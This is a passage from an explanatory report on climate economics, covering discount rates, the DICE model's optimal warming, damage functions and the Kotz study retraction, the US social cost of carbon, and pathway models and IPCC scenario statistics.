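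Nordhaus illustrates the objection with a thought experiment, reproduced in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*. Scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01 per cent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that Stern's method would justify paying 15 per cent of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it, which he calls completely absurd. This happens because a ρ of 0.1 per cent hardly reduces the weight of losses many centuries away, so small annual losses that continue forever add up to a very large total.

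The example is a good reason to be wary of a near-zero ρ when harm is tiny, distant and permanent. It is a weaker objection to Stern's conclusion about climate change, because that harm has already begun and much of it will fall on people born this century.

The market argument works only if someone invests the $10 and passes the proceeds on to those who suffer the damage. If people today spend the money on themselves, they leave no compensation for the damage. Another weakness is that market rates reflect the choices of people saving for their own lives or their children's, and those who will live in 2126 can't take part in those choices.

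Markets do not provide a single rate either. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a safe return of 2 per cent a year and a premium of 5 percentage points for investments as risky as the economy as a whole. They assume that climate investments carry half of that risk, which gives a rate of 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 per cent. The rate would be 2 per cent if climate investments carried none of the risk and 7 per cent if they carried all of it. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that estimates of this share have "a thin empirical basis". At a constant rate of 2 per cent, the 2°C limit passes the cost–benefit test in their model, so an economist can accept Nordhaus's method of taking the rate from markets and still support the limit.

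Uncertainty about the discount rate favours using a lower one. Suppose 1.4 and 5.5 per cent are equally likely to be correct. Harm of $100 in a century is worth either $25 or $0.47 today, an average of about $12.70. A single rate of about 2.1 per cent gives the same value, although the midpoint of the two rates is 3.45 per cent. The low rate dominates the average because the high one reduces distant harm almost to nothing. DICE-2023 includes an adjustment of this kind for uncertain growth, so its discount rate declines over time. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's low rate but also thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they assumed.

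Averaging makes sense when people are unsure about a fact, such as future growth. It is harder to justify when they disagree about how much future people should count, because no later observation will show who was right. That dispute is little closer to being settled than when it began. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) argues against choosing any single rate and compares policies across a set of reasonable ones. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds an AI sector to DICE-2023, tests its results at three rates.

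### How the optimum moved

In DICE-2016, the optimal policy let the world warm by about 3.5°C by 2100. Nordhaus's Nobel lecture, which used a slightly different variant, gives "over 3°C". The optimum in the previous version, DICE-2013, was 0.2°C lower, according to *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*. DICE-2023, the first revision after DICE-2016, lowered the optimum by nearly a degree, to 2.6°C.

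Several changes contributed to the fall. Barrage and Nordhaus raised the estimated damage at 3°C from about 2 per cent of output to 3.1 per cent. They lowered the average discount rate for this century from 4.2 to 3.9 per cent in the draft, and allowed for cuts in other greenhouse gases as well as industrial CO2. They also replaced the carbon-cycle model. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) found that, in optimal runs, DICE-2016 had much more CO2 in the air than DICE-2023, even though its emissions were lower. DICE-2016 overestimated how much CO2 would stay in the air, which made low temperatures look harder to reach than they were.

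The draft also contains the optimal warming in 2100 for a range of constant discount rates:

| Discount rate | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0°C |
| 4% | 2.9°C |
| 3% | 2.6°C |
| 2% | 2.2°C |
| 1% | 1.9°C |

Most of the change in the optimum comes at discount rates below 3 per cent. With the draft's standard discounting but nearly three times the damage, the optimum is 1.9°C, about the same as at a discount rate of 1 per cent. A low rate also leads people in the model to save more for the future, so the economy grows faster and emissions are slightly higher in the first years.

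### Updating DICE to reach the UN limits

*Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (Hänsel, Drupp, Johansson and five other researchers, 2020) tested whether the 3.5°C optimum depended on outdated inputs. It kept the structure of DICE-2016 and changed its parts one after another.

They first replaced the carbon cycle and adjusted the temperature response to match advanced climate models. They adopted a newer survey of damage estimates, in which 3°C of warming reduces output by 6.7 per cent instead of 2.1. For ρ and η, they used the views of 173 experts alongside Nordhaus's values of 1.5 per cent and 1.45. The median expert chose 0.5 per cent for ρ and 1 for η. They also lowered the expected warming from other gases, such as methane. Finally, they let CO2 removal exceed emissions from 2050, more than a century earlier than in DICE-2016, and limited how fast emissions could fall.

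| Model after each change | Optimum with Nordhaus's discounting | Optimum with the median ρ and η |
|---|---|---|
| Original DICE-2016 | 3.5°C | 2.5°C |
| New physics | just under 3°C | – |
| Higher damage | 2.2°C | 1.7°C |
| Less warming from other gases | 2.0°C | 1.5°C |
| Earlier CO2 removal and slower cuts | 2.0°C | 1.4°C |

They also ran the finished model separately with each expert's pair of values. In 76 per cent of these runs the optimal warming in 2100 was below 2°C, and in 32 per cent it was below 1.5°C. The median was 1.8°C.

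The first column is more surprising because Nordhaus's discounting had looked like the main obstacle to the UN limits, yet Hänsel and colleagues reached 2.0°C without changing it. They did so mostly by using better physics and higher damage estimates. Discounting accounts for the remaining gap between 2.0 and 1.4°C, and they found that it had the largest single effect on the results.

Some of their changes are better supported than others. The new carbon cycle corrected a known fault, and Nordhaus later adopted a similar one. The damage estimate is more contentious. Barrage and Nordhaus had reservations about the survey's sample and procedures, and their standard runs use less than half of its figure. For the other gases, Hänsel and colleagues took lower emissions from a scenario designed to meet a strict climate target. DICE-2016 treats those emissions as given, so the model includes the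 benefit of the cuts but not their cost. The change to other gases lowered the optimum by about 0.2°C.

The option of removing CO2 made a difference of less than 0.1°C in their calculations. Rebonato, Kainth and colleagues, in *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions*, found it much more important. In their version of DICE, with updated costs for removing CO2 and cutting emissions, the optimal warming is 1.5 to 2°C, provided that people remove CO2 on a large scale.

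### What to make of two optima

The same model can support both 3.5 and 2°C, depending on its assumptions, so neither number is a finding about the climate in the way that the warming per tonne of CO2 is. Turner (2019), a former British financial regulator, argued that the 3.5°C figure showed Nordhaus was misapplying sophisticated modelling to a decision under extreme uncertainty. Hänsel and colleagues note that the Nobel committee rewarded Nordhaus's method, not his policy advice.

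Nordhaus defends the model on the grounds that its accounts stay consistent whatever the user assumes. Anyone who dislikes his discount rate or his forecast of output can replace it, and the rest of the model adjusts. Hänsel and colleagues did this. Their work lets people who disagree about the optimum see how much of their disagreement is about physics, how much is about damage, and how much is about the claims of future people, which a 2°C limit alone doesn't show. DICE-2016 was wrong on the physics, and more research could narrow the disagreement about damage, but research can't settle the claims of future people. Barrage and Nordhaus renamed their main scenario from "optimal" to "cost–benefit optimal" to emphasise that it depends on putting a money value on harm.

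This is a good defence of using DICE to work out what each assumption implies, but a weaker defence of quoting its optimum as a target, because speeches and headlines tend to give the number without the assumptions. It also applies mainly to assumptions that a user can change with a single setting. No single setting changes the fact that the model has only one average consumer, so a loss to a poor farmer counts the same as an equal loss to a rich investor. This is hard to reconcile with a high η. If a dollar matters less to future people because they are richer, it should also matter more to poor people, including those in the future.

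Growth is the easiest of these assumptions to overlook and perhaps the most important. In the draft, world output rises from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100 under current policies, an average of about 2.2 per cent a year. Climate damage of 5 per cent in 2100 would cancel little more than two years of that growth. Growth also raises the discount rate through g, which further reduces the present value of future harm.

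Nordhaus also projected growth much less accurately than temperature. The 1992 version of DICE projected the warming in 2015 almost exactly, but it put world output in 2100 at $109 trillion, less than the world already produced in 2015 by the current measure. A change in how economists convert currencies explains much of the gap, but Barrage and Nordhaus still call the history of these projections "a complete disaster". Users can enter a lower growth rate, but in the standard equations warming does not affect how fast productivity grows.

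## Damage estimates and the social cost of carbon

DICE represents all the harm from warming with one equation, the damage function, which gives the share of output lost at each temperature. Economists also use damage functions to calculate the social cost of carbon, the discounted money value of the harm done by one more tonne of CO2. They run a model with and without a small extra pulse of emissions, then add up the discounted difference in consumption over centuries. Barrage and Nordhaus call damage one of the "thorniest" issues in climate economics. According to *Recalibrating climate risk*, a report based on experts' views, damage estimates for 3°C of warming can differ fourteenfold.

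### Where a damage function comes from

One method is to estimate how warming affects crops, deaths, energy use and coasts, put a price on each effect and add them up. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) did this with a new model, GIVE, and estimated $185 per tonne. Temperature-related deaths account for $90, crops for $84, energy for about $9 and sea-level rise for $2. The sea-level figure is small partly because sea level responds slowly to CO2, and partly because the model assumes that every coastal region plans ahead and adapts in the best possible way.

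A reader can check a sum of this kind line by line, but it leaves out any damage that nobody has managed to price. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acknowledges in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) that its estimates implicitly value such damage at zero and are therefore probably too low.

Another method is to ask experts for their judgement. This can cover things that nobody has measured, such as the collapse of a state or an ecosystem, but the answers depend on which experts are asked. *Recalibrating climate risk* suggests reporting ranges, such as damage of 44 to 88 per cent of output at 3°C. The DICE figure for the same warming is 3.1 per cent.

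Economists can also compare a country's output in warmer and cooler years. Because they compare each country with itself, they don't have to explain why Norway is richer than Niger. It is harder to know how long the loss lasts. Suppose a hot year cuts output by 1 per cent. If the economy catches up the next year, fifty hot years in a row leave it 1 per cent poorer than it would have been. If it never catches up and loses another 1 per cent each year, it ends up about 39 per cent poorer. Much of the gap between low and high damage estimates comes from different assumptions about whether economies catch up. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* uses DICE-2016 as the low end of the literature. For the high end, it uses a 2015 study by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, in a version where the temperatures of the previous five years affect growth.

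Yearly comparisons may also overstate the damage from a hotter climate, because people can adapt to a lasting change by planting other crops or installing air conditioning. But they may understate it too, because one hot year doesn't melt an ice sheet or submerge a city.

### The loss at 2, 3 and 6°C

DICE-2023 multiplies the square of the warming by 0.003467:

| Warming | Calculation | Share of output lost |
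|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.003467 × 4 | 1.4% |
| 3°C | 0.003467 × 9 | 3.1% |
| 6°C | 0.003467 × 36 | 12.5% |

Barrage and Nordhaus built the damage figure for 3°C of warming from three components. A survey of published studies gave 1.6 per cent, although most of those studies leave out extreme weather, social unrest, species loss and ocean acidification. A study of tipping points added 1 per cent. The last 0.5 per cent is their own judgement of the damage that the other two components leave out.

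The 6°C figure is just the 3°C figure multiplied by four, and it is hard to believe. In 1975 Nordhaus put the range of past climates, which included an ice-covered Europe, at about 5°C. On the burning embers diagram, nearly every risk is already very high at 4°C. In DICE, however, a world that warmed by 6°C would lose only about as much output as six years of ordinary growth adds. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the damage function to estimates for warming of up to 4°C, call it "not well-suited" to higher temperatures, and note that its smooth curve doesn't allow for thresholds.

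The tipping-point component shows how little evidence supports the curve at 6°C. It comes from *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), which estimated a loss of about 1 per cent at 3°C but only 1.4 per cent at 6°C. DICE makes the component grow with the square of the temperature, so it reaches 4 per cent at 6°C. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, since the study left out some tipping points, some of the links between them and some kinds of harm. In a *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), Dietz, Rising and colleagues agree with their critics that the study's figures are "probable underestimates", but still consider them a useful foundation. Neither 1.4 nor 4 per cent is based on observations of an economy at 6°C.

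Warming of more than 4 to 5°C by 2100 has become less likely. Broeders and Mongelli report in *The Paris Agreement ten years later* that climate scientists are retiring the scenario that led to it, because coal demand is falling and renewable energy is spreading quickly. A social cost of carbon still depends on estimates of damage at high temperatures, because it adds up damage over centuries and includes cases in which the climate turns out to be very sensitive to carbon dioxide.

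### Pindyck's charge of false precision

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, criticised damage functions in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He argued that a model needs to include the damage at temperatures far outside human experience, because a catastrophe there could matter more than everything else. Economists can't derive that damage from theory, since nothing in it implies that damage rises with the square of warming rather than, say, the cube. They can't estimate it from data either, because nobody has observed a modern economy at 5°C of warming. So modellers pick a convenient equation and fit it to estimates for mild warming. The model then converts their guess into dollars per tonne, which gives policymakers a false impression of knowledge. Pindyck concluded that these models are "close to useless" for analysing policy.

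Pindyck's premises are still true for high warming, and Barrage and Nordhaus largely accept them. The premises have become weaker for warming of 2 or 3°C, because newer research is available. Rennert and colleagues could use recent studies of deaths, harvests and energy use, while earlier official estimates relied largely on research that was decades old. Pindyck's conclusion also goes further than his premises justify. A model with an unreliable damage function can still show how much a result depends on that function, which is how Hänsel and colleagues used DICE.

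The usual reply to Pindyck is that governments have to compare costs and benefits anyway, and that leaving out a number amounts to using zero. A US appeals court took this view in a case about vehicle fuel-efficiency standards. The government had counted the costs of the standards in dollars but put no value on the CO2 emissions they would prevent, because estimates varied so much. The court answered that the value was certainly not zero. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) dates the EPA's use of the social cost of carbon from that 2008 ruling.

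This is a good reply to anyone who wants to leave climate damage out of the calculation, but it doesn't fully answer Pindyck, who also wanted a price on carbon. He proposed basing that price on rough, openly subjective estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. This wouldn't make the number more accurate, but people would be less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

### Weitzman's fat tails

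Martin Weitzman, who had already questioned economists' confidence in any one discount rate, turned to the probability of catastrophe in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have only limited data for estimating how strongly the climate responds to CO2, so they can't rule out a very strong response. He argued that the distribution therefore has a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Meanwhile, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people approach destitution. If it rises faster than the probability falls, the worst cases dominate the probability-weighted sum.

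A small example shows how this works. With the DICE draft's η of 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 32 times as much if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 1,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth. The table multiplies these values by two invented sets of probabilities:

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Probability (fat tail) | Value × probability | Probability (thinner tail) | Value × probability |
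|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tenth | 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 |
| a hundredth | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| a thousandth | 32,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.32 | 1 in 10 million | 0.003 |

With the fat tail, each worse disaster adds more to the total, which grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It implies that society should be willing to give up almost anything to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures, and that an analysis based on the most likely outcome misses what matters most. With the thinner tail, worse disasters add less and less to the total, and the ordinary analysis works.

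Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough relative to people's aversion to risk, as in the left half of the table. The value of an extra dollar has to keep rising without limit as consumption approaches zero, which implies that people would pay almost everything they own to avoid a minute probability of ruin, though nobody behaves that way about asteroids. Society also has to be unable to notice that things are going badly and act in time.

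He is right about the theorem, and Weitzman accepted that it no longer gives an infinite answer if one caps how bad a catastrophe can be. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap, and nobody knows where to set it. Learning in time is also difficult when the warming from CO2 lasts for centuries. Later evidence has weakened Weitzman's case more than any of this. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that a doubling of CO2 would eventually warm the world by 2 to 5°C, which makes extreme values less likely than they were in the studies he used. There is still good reason to use the average over many possible outcomes rather than the middle one, as Rennert and colleagues do. Their $185 is the average of 10,000 runs, most of which lie between $44 and $413.

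### Larger estimates from global temperature

Some recent studies find far more damage than DICE does. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used the global average temperature, whereas earlier researchers had compared each country's output with its own temperature. The global average varies naturally from year to year, for instance with El Niño or after a volcanic eruption. Bilal and Känzig estimated that an unexpected rise of 1°C cuts world output by 12 per cent within several years, about six times as much as previous research suggested. Their social cost of carbon was $1,056 per tonne. In a later version, the long-run loss is more than 20 per cent for each degree and the social cost is above $1,200 per tonne.

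Bilal and Känzig attribute the difference to extreme weather. Storms, heavy rain and extreme heat follow global temperature more closely than local temperature, so the older method missed much of the harm. This is physically plausible, but the statistical evidence is thin. A study of countries can draw on thousands of observations, whereas the world has only one average temperature a year and about sixty years of good economic data. Oil shocks, financial crises and other events also affected the whole world in those years, and their influence is hard to remove completely. Bilal and Känzig try to control for them, and the result holds in many of their tests. Their estimate also extrapolates from natural swings of a few tenths of a degree to permanent warming of several degrees.

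Even if the true figure is only half of Bilal and Känzig's estimate, the standard estimates are much too low. Their figure would also change the politics, because they find that a country as large as the United States would gain from cutting its emissions even if no other country cut theirs.

### The study that Uzbekistan distorted

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They compared economic growth in regions within countries with temperature and rainfall, including daily swings and extremes as well as averages, and estimated how long the effects last. They projected that by mid-century incomes would be 19 per cent lower than without further climate change, an annual loss of $38 trillion, or six times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. With high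 emissions, they projected that world output in 2100 would be 62 per cent lower.

According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, the study was the second most cited climate paper in the media that year, and the US government and the World Bank used its analysis and data for financial planning. Its most influential user was the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors whose scenarios help banks test how they would cope with climate change. In November 2024, the NGFS adopted the study's damage function for its long-term scenarios (NGFS, 2024). Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* reports that projected losses tripled, to 15 per cent of world output by 2050 with 2°C of warming and 30 per cent by 2100 with 3°C.

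Solomon Hsiang of Stanford and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, then repeated the analysis, leaving out one country at a time. Most countries made little difference, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss fell from 19 to 6 per cent in 2050 and from 62 to 23 per cent in 2100. In the data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90 per cent in 2000 and rose by more than 90 per cent in some regions in 2010. According to the World Bank, the country's annual growth stayed between −0.2 and 7.7 per cent over four decades.

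PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the false collapse to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates when they should have used rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so output seemed to plunge between 1999 and 2000. A few numbers like this can distort estimates from a large dataset because a standard regression minimises squared errors, which gives a swing of 90 per cent 900 times the weight of a swing of 3 per cent. The model then attributes the larger swing to that year's weather.

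Kotz and his colleagues corrected the data and changed the method. They dropped growth figures that spanned two data sources and added a term to remove economic trends unrelated to climate. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) reports a revised loss of 17 per cent, or $32 trillion a year, five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. Leaving out Uzbekistan changed this estimate less than it had changed the original one.

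Hsiang objected that they had changed the experiment's set-up to get the answer they wanted. Another critic, Christof Schötz, had argued that neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so the study had much less independent evidence than it seemed to have. The revision allowed for such links within 500 kilometres, and the likely range widened from 11–29 per cent to 6–31 per cent. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this still ignored strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone.

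Nature decided that the changes were too extensive for a correction. The three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), planned to submit a new version. On the same day, NGFS (2025) warned users of its scenarios about the retraction and promised a new method for the next set, due at the end of 2026. The NGFS's estimates of the costs of cutting emissions, and its short-term scenarios, didn't depend on the study.

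The 17 per cent figure is possible but not established. Kotz and his colleagues chose the new controls after they knew how the error had affected their result, and the bottom of their new range matches the 6 per cent that their critics obtained. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the wider field by noting that its own estimates, from different data, are of a similar order of magnitude. This gives some support for large losses, but the comparison is too rough to distinguish 17 per cent from 10. The article also cites a critique by Hopper (2026), who argues that Kotz and his colleagues exaggerated the damage by adding up delayed effects over many years without letting them fade.

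The retraction doesn't affect the social cost of carbon in US regulation, because the EPA had finished its estimate five months before the study appeared.

### What a tonne was worth in Washington

US agencies have to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. They value a cut in emissions by multiplying the tonnes avoided by the social cost of carbon. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and prevents 10 million tonnes of CO2. At $51 a tonne, the climate benefit is $510 million, so the rule would need other benefits to justify its cost. At $190 a tonne, the climate benefit is $1.9 billion, which exceeds the cost on its own. By 2022 the government had used the social cost of carbon in more than 60 major regulations, covering everything from household appliances to power plants.

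| Period | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration (2019 rule) | 1–8 | 7% and 3% | United States |
| Biden administration, from 2021 | 51 | 3% | World |
| EPA method of 2023 | 190 | 2%, declining over time | World |
| Second Trump administration, from 2025 | none | – | United States |

The Obama administration set up a working group of agencies in 2009 to agree on one set of values for the social cost of carbon that the whole government would use. President Trump disbanded it in 2017, and President Biden brought it back in 2021 along with its old estimates, adjusted for inflation.

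The first Trump administration's low values owed almost nothing to new evidence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the EPA used models and assumptions similar to the working group's but counted only harm within the United States. At a 3 per cent discount rate, this explains most of the difference between the working group's $51 and the EPA's $8. Raising the rate to 7 per cent cut the EPA's figure to $1.

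The increase under Biden had mixed causes. The EPA averaged the results of three damage functions. One adds up sectors in small regions, another is the GIVE function of Rennert and colleagues, and the third comes from a survey of published estimates. Because GIVE is part of the EPA's method, the closeness of $185 and $190 is not independent confirmation. But Rennert and colleagues also changed the older DICE-2016 calculation one step at a time, which helps to separate the causes:

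| Step | Dollars per tonne | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 44 | – |
| New climate model, projections and discounting method, starting at 3% | 59 | 1.3 |
| New damage functions | 80 | 1.4 |
| Discount rate starting at 2% | 185 | 2.3 |

They attribute 74 per cent of the increase to the last step and 15 per cent to the damage functions. These shares depend partly on the order of the steps. Each step multiplies the result of the one before, so the same proportional change adds more dollars the later it comes. Comparing the multipliers is fairer, and the discount rate still mattered most. Barrage and Nordhaus similarly find that different models give similar estimates at any given discount rate. In their own model the social cost is $32 at a discount rate of 5 per cent, $87 at 3 per cent and $485 at 1 per cent, while nearly tripling the damage raises it only from $50 to $124. *Trends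 and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds the same sensitivity across published estimates. Adding one percentage point to the pure rate of time preference lowers them by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of CO2.

The discount rate changed partly for factual reasons, however. The EPA based its rates on inflation-adjusted market interest rates, which had fallen substantially over the previous decades. This fall is a reason to lower the discount rate for anyone who agrees with Nordhaus that it should come from markets, but not for anyone who agrees with Stern that market rates are the wrong guide.

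No measurement can settle whether the social cost of carbon should include harm outside the United States. Those who prefer a domestic figure argue that US regulations impose costs on Americans and should be judged by what Americans gain. In 2003, the White House budget office also told agencies to focus on domestic effects. Supporters of a global figure reply that harm abroad also affects Americans, and that other countries are more likely to cut their emissions if the United States counts the harm it does to them. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate. If every country counted only its own losses, each would ignore most of the damage its emissions cause.

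### From a disputed number to none

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. The White House then went further than it had in his first term when Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies that the cases requiring them to put a money value on emissions would be "few to none". Clark added that where a law requires agencies to consider emissions, they should do the minimum and count only domestic effects unless the law requires otherwise. Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

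Clark's main argument resembles Pindyck's. He says the uncertainties are too great, and that comparing such doubtful figures with more concrete costs would mislead the public. His list of uncertainties includes economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate, which are all hard to predict. It also includes whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, on which the evidence is not in serious doubt. Pindyck thought the models might be missing a catastrophe, so the true cost could be far higher, but Clark uses the uncertainty as a reason to enter no figure. Since the analysis still counts the cost of regulation in dollars, this has the same effect as entering zero. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped to develop the official figure, told Friedman, a reporter, that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

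By late 2026 the dispute had moved from the social cost of a tonne of CO2 to whether the EPA may regulate greenhouse gases. In February the agency revoked its 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public, which had been the legal basis for its climate rules. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) report in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that the agency relied on legal arguments and did not attack the science. In September it repealed the limits on CO2 from power plants (Kovac, *Trump repeals emissions regulations of fossil-fuel power plants*). Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) write in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that the agency also proposed to declare that it has no authority over such emissions under the Clean Air Act. Their environmental group, NRDC, is suing over the repeal and accuses the agency of hiding the repeal's full impacts.

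A later president could restore a social cost of carbon by executive order, as Biden did when he took office in 2021. But if the courts accept the EPA's view of its powers, the agency would have no power-plant rule in which to use the number unless Congress changed the law.

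## Models that search for the cheapest pathway to a target

A social cost of carbon is only as reliable as the damage estimate behind it, so many modellers avoid estimating damage. They take a temperature limit as given and work out which energy sources, land use and technologies could keep the world within it, often at the lowest cost. These pathway models can't show whether the limit is worth meeting.

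*Integrative Assessment of Mitigation, Impacts, and Adaptation to Climate Change* (Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1994), a collection of papers from a 1993 workshop near Vienna, includes an early argument for this approach. Ferenc Toth, reviewing the field there, wrote that cost–benefit models justified only modest spending to slow climate change. But the models handled extreme events badly and had very little data on harm to ecosystems. He suggested borrowing the "critical load" from acid-rain policy, a ceiling that modellers accept before they calculate the cost of staying under it. Toth wasn't sure that science could supply such a ceiling for the climate. Governments eventually set one by agreeing on 2°C.

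Four of the best-known pathway models are REMIND, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research; MESSAGEix, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA); IMAGE, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL; and GCAM, from a US government laboratory and the University of Maryland. REMIND and MESSAGEix usually solve for the whole century at once, so the choices in each period take full account of later prices. IMAGE and GCAM solve one period at a time, using that period's prices.

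### One run from start to finish

*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) describes seven new scenarios that climate scientists will use for the next IPCC report. One of them, Low, comes from MESSAGEix and a linked land-use model. It is designed to give a likely chance (more than 66 per cent) of keeping warming below 2°C.

Modellers start the run by choosing one of five standard storylines about population and income, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Low uses the second, in which present trends broadly continue and the population peaks at 10.1 billion around 2080. The team then uses population and income to estimate how much transport, heating, steel and food people will want.

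The team then enters a cost for each technology, from coal plants to heat pumps, along with the rate at which that cost will fall and a limit on how fast the technology can spread. Some of these forecasts have been badly wrong.

The team then adds the climate target, usually as a carbon budget or a carbon price. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for the Low scenario. Emissions in 2030 should be close to what governments have pledged, and CO2 emissions should reach net zero around 2070. Carbon prices start higher in rich countries and converge on one global price by 2070.

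In a model that solves for the whole century, the computer now looks for the plan with the smallest total cost:

total cost = sum over all years of (cost in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate. The plan has to meet demand in every year, respect the limits on growth and keep total net emissions within the budget. The emissions budget works like a price on CO2. Suppose a megawatt-hour of electricity costs $50 from coal, which releases about a tonne of CO2, and $80 from a clean source. The clean source becomes cheaper once emitting a tonne of CO2 costs more than $30. If emissions would still exceed the budget at that price, the price has to rise until enough coal plants close.

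Finally, the team checks the temperature by feeding the emissions into a simple climate model that runs in seconds. Hausfather used 841 versions of a model called FaIR, each consistent with past warming but with a different sensitivity to CO2. In the Low scenario, people emit a net 673 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2024 to 2100, and median warming in 2100 is 1.8°C, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of 1.3 to 2.7°C. If too many versions exceed the temperature limit, the team lowers the carbon budget and solves for the cheapest pathway again.

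Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the teams to leave out the effects of climate change on people and nature, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice. The economy in these runs therefore grows as if warming did no harm, an omission that matters most in the hottest scenarios.

### How thousands of runs become one table

For its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC collected more than 3,000 scenarios from modelling teams. It dropped those that didn't match recent data or lacked the detail for a temperature estimate, which left 1,202. It then used simple climate models to estimate the warming in each scenario and sorted the scenarios into eight categories by the result. The strictest category contains 97 scenarios with a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. For each category,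 the IPCC reports a median and the range that covers the middle 90 per cent of scenarios. The 43 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions between 2019 and 2030 that is often quoted as necessary is the median for the strictest category, and the range is 34 to 60 per cent.

Teams submit whatever scenarios they have run for their own projects, and some submit far more than others, so the scenarios are not a random sample, though they may look like a poll or a set of repeated measurements. For example, a category might contain ten runs, eight from one model with about 12 billion tonnes of CO2 removed a year and two from another with about 4 billion. The median is 12 billion. If the team using the second model submits ten more runs like its first two, the median drops to 4 billion, even though the new runs add no information about the world.

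Real sets of scenarios can be nearly as lopsided. The IPCC's 2014 report included 900 mitigation scenarios from about 30 models, but only 76 of them, from five models, had enough data for a carbon budget with a likely chance of staying below 2°C. When a model finds no way to meet a target, its team has no run to submit, so the least hopeful results are missing.

The median of 43 per cent is a rough estimate of what the target would require if the modellers' assumptions hold, not a forecast of what will happen. Every run in the strictest category meets the target because the modellers required it to. CICERO's *Can we really limit global warming to “well below” two degrees centigrade?* (2017), a commentary from a climate research institute in Oslo, answers yes, "but only in a model", and notes that most such scenarios start with an ideal climate policy in every country at once.

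Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, tried to avoid the sampling problem by giving eight global modelling teams the same instructions and asking each for the same three scenarios. This makes differences between models much easier to see. Their scenarios also leave out the rapid cuts from 2020 that often appear in older collections but never happened. Still, there are only eight models and their builders know each other's work, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements.

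### Why the cheapest plan removes CO2 later

In many older scenarios for 2°C, emissions fall more slowly than the carbon budget seems to require, and people remove very large amounts of CO2 from the air in the second half of the century. Modellers call this negative emissions or carbon dioxide removal. Most of the runs relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb CO2 as they grow, a power station or refinery turns them into energy, and the operator captures the CO2 and pumps it underground. Because the operator can also sell the energy, BECCS looks cheaper in a model than a method that only removes CO2.

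The models produce this plan because modellers usually applied the budget only to the net total emitted by 2100. With a budget of 600 billion tonnes, people could emit that much and stop, or emit 1,000 billion and later remove 400 billion. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the second plan makes the world about 0.18°C warmer at its peak, but a model that limits only the final total doesn't penalize the extra warming.

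The discount rate then decides between the two. The table shows what it costs in today's money to remove a tonne of CO2 in the future for $200:

| Discount rate | Removal in 25 years | Removal in 50 years | Removal in 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $59 | $17 | $5 |
| 2% | $122 | $74 | $45 |

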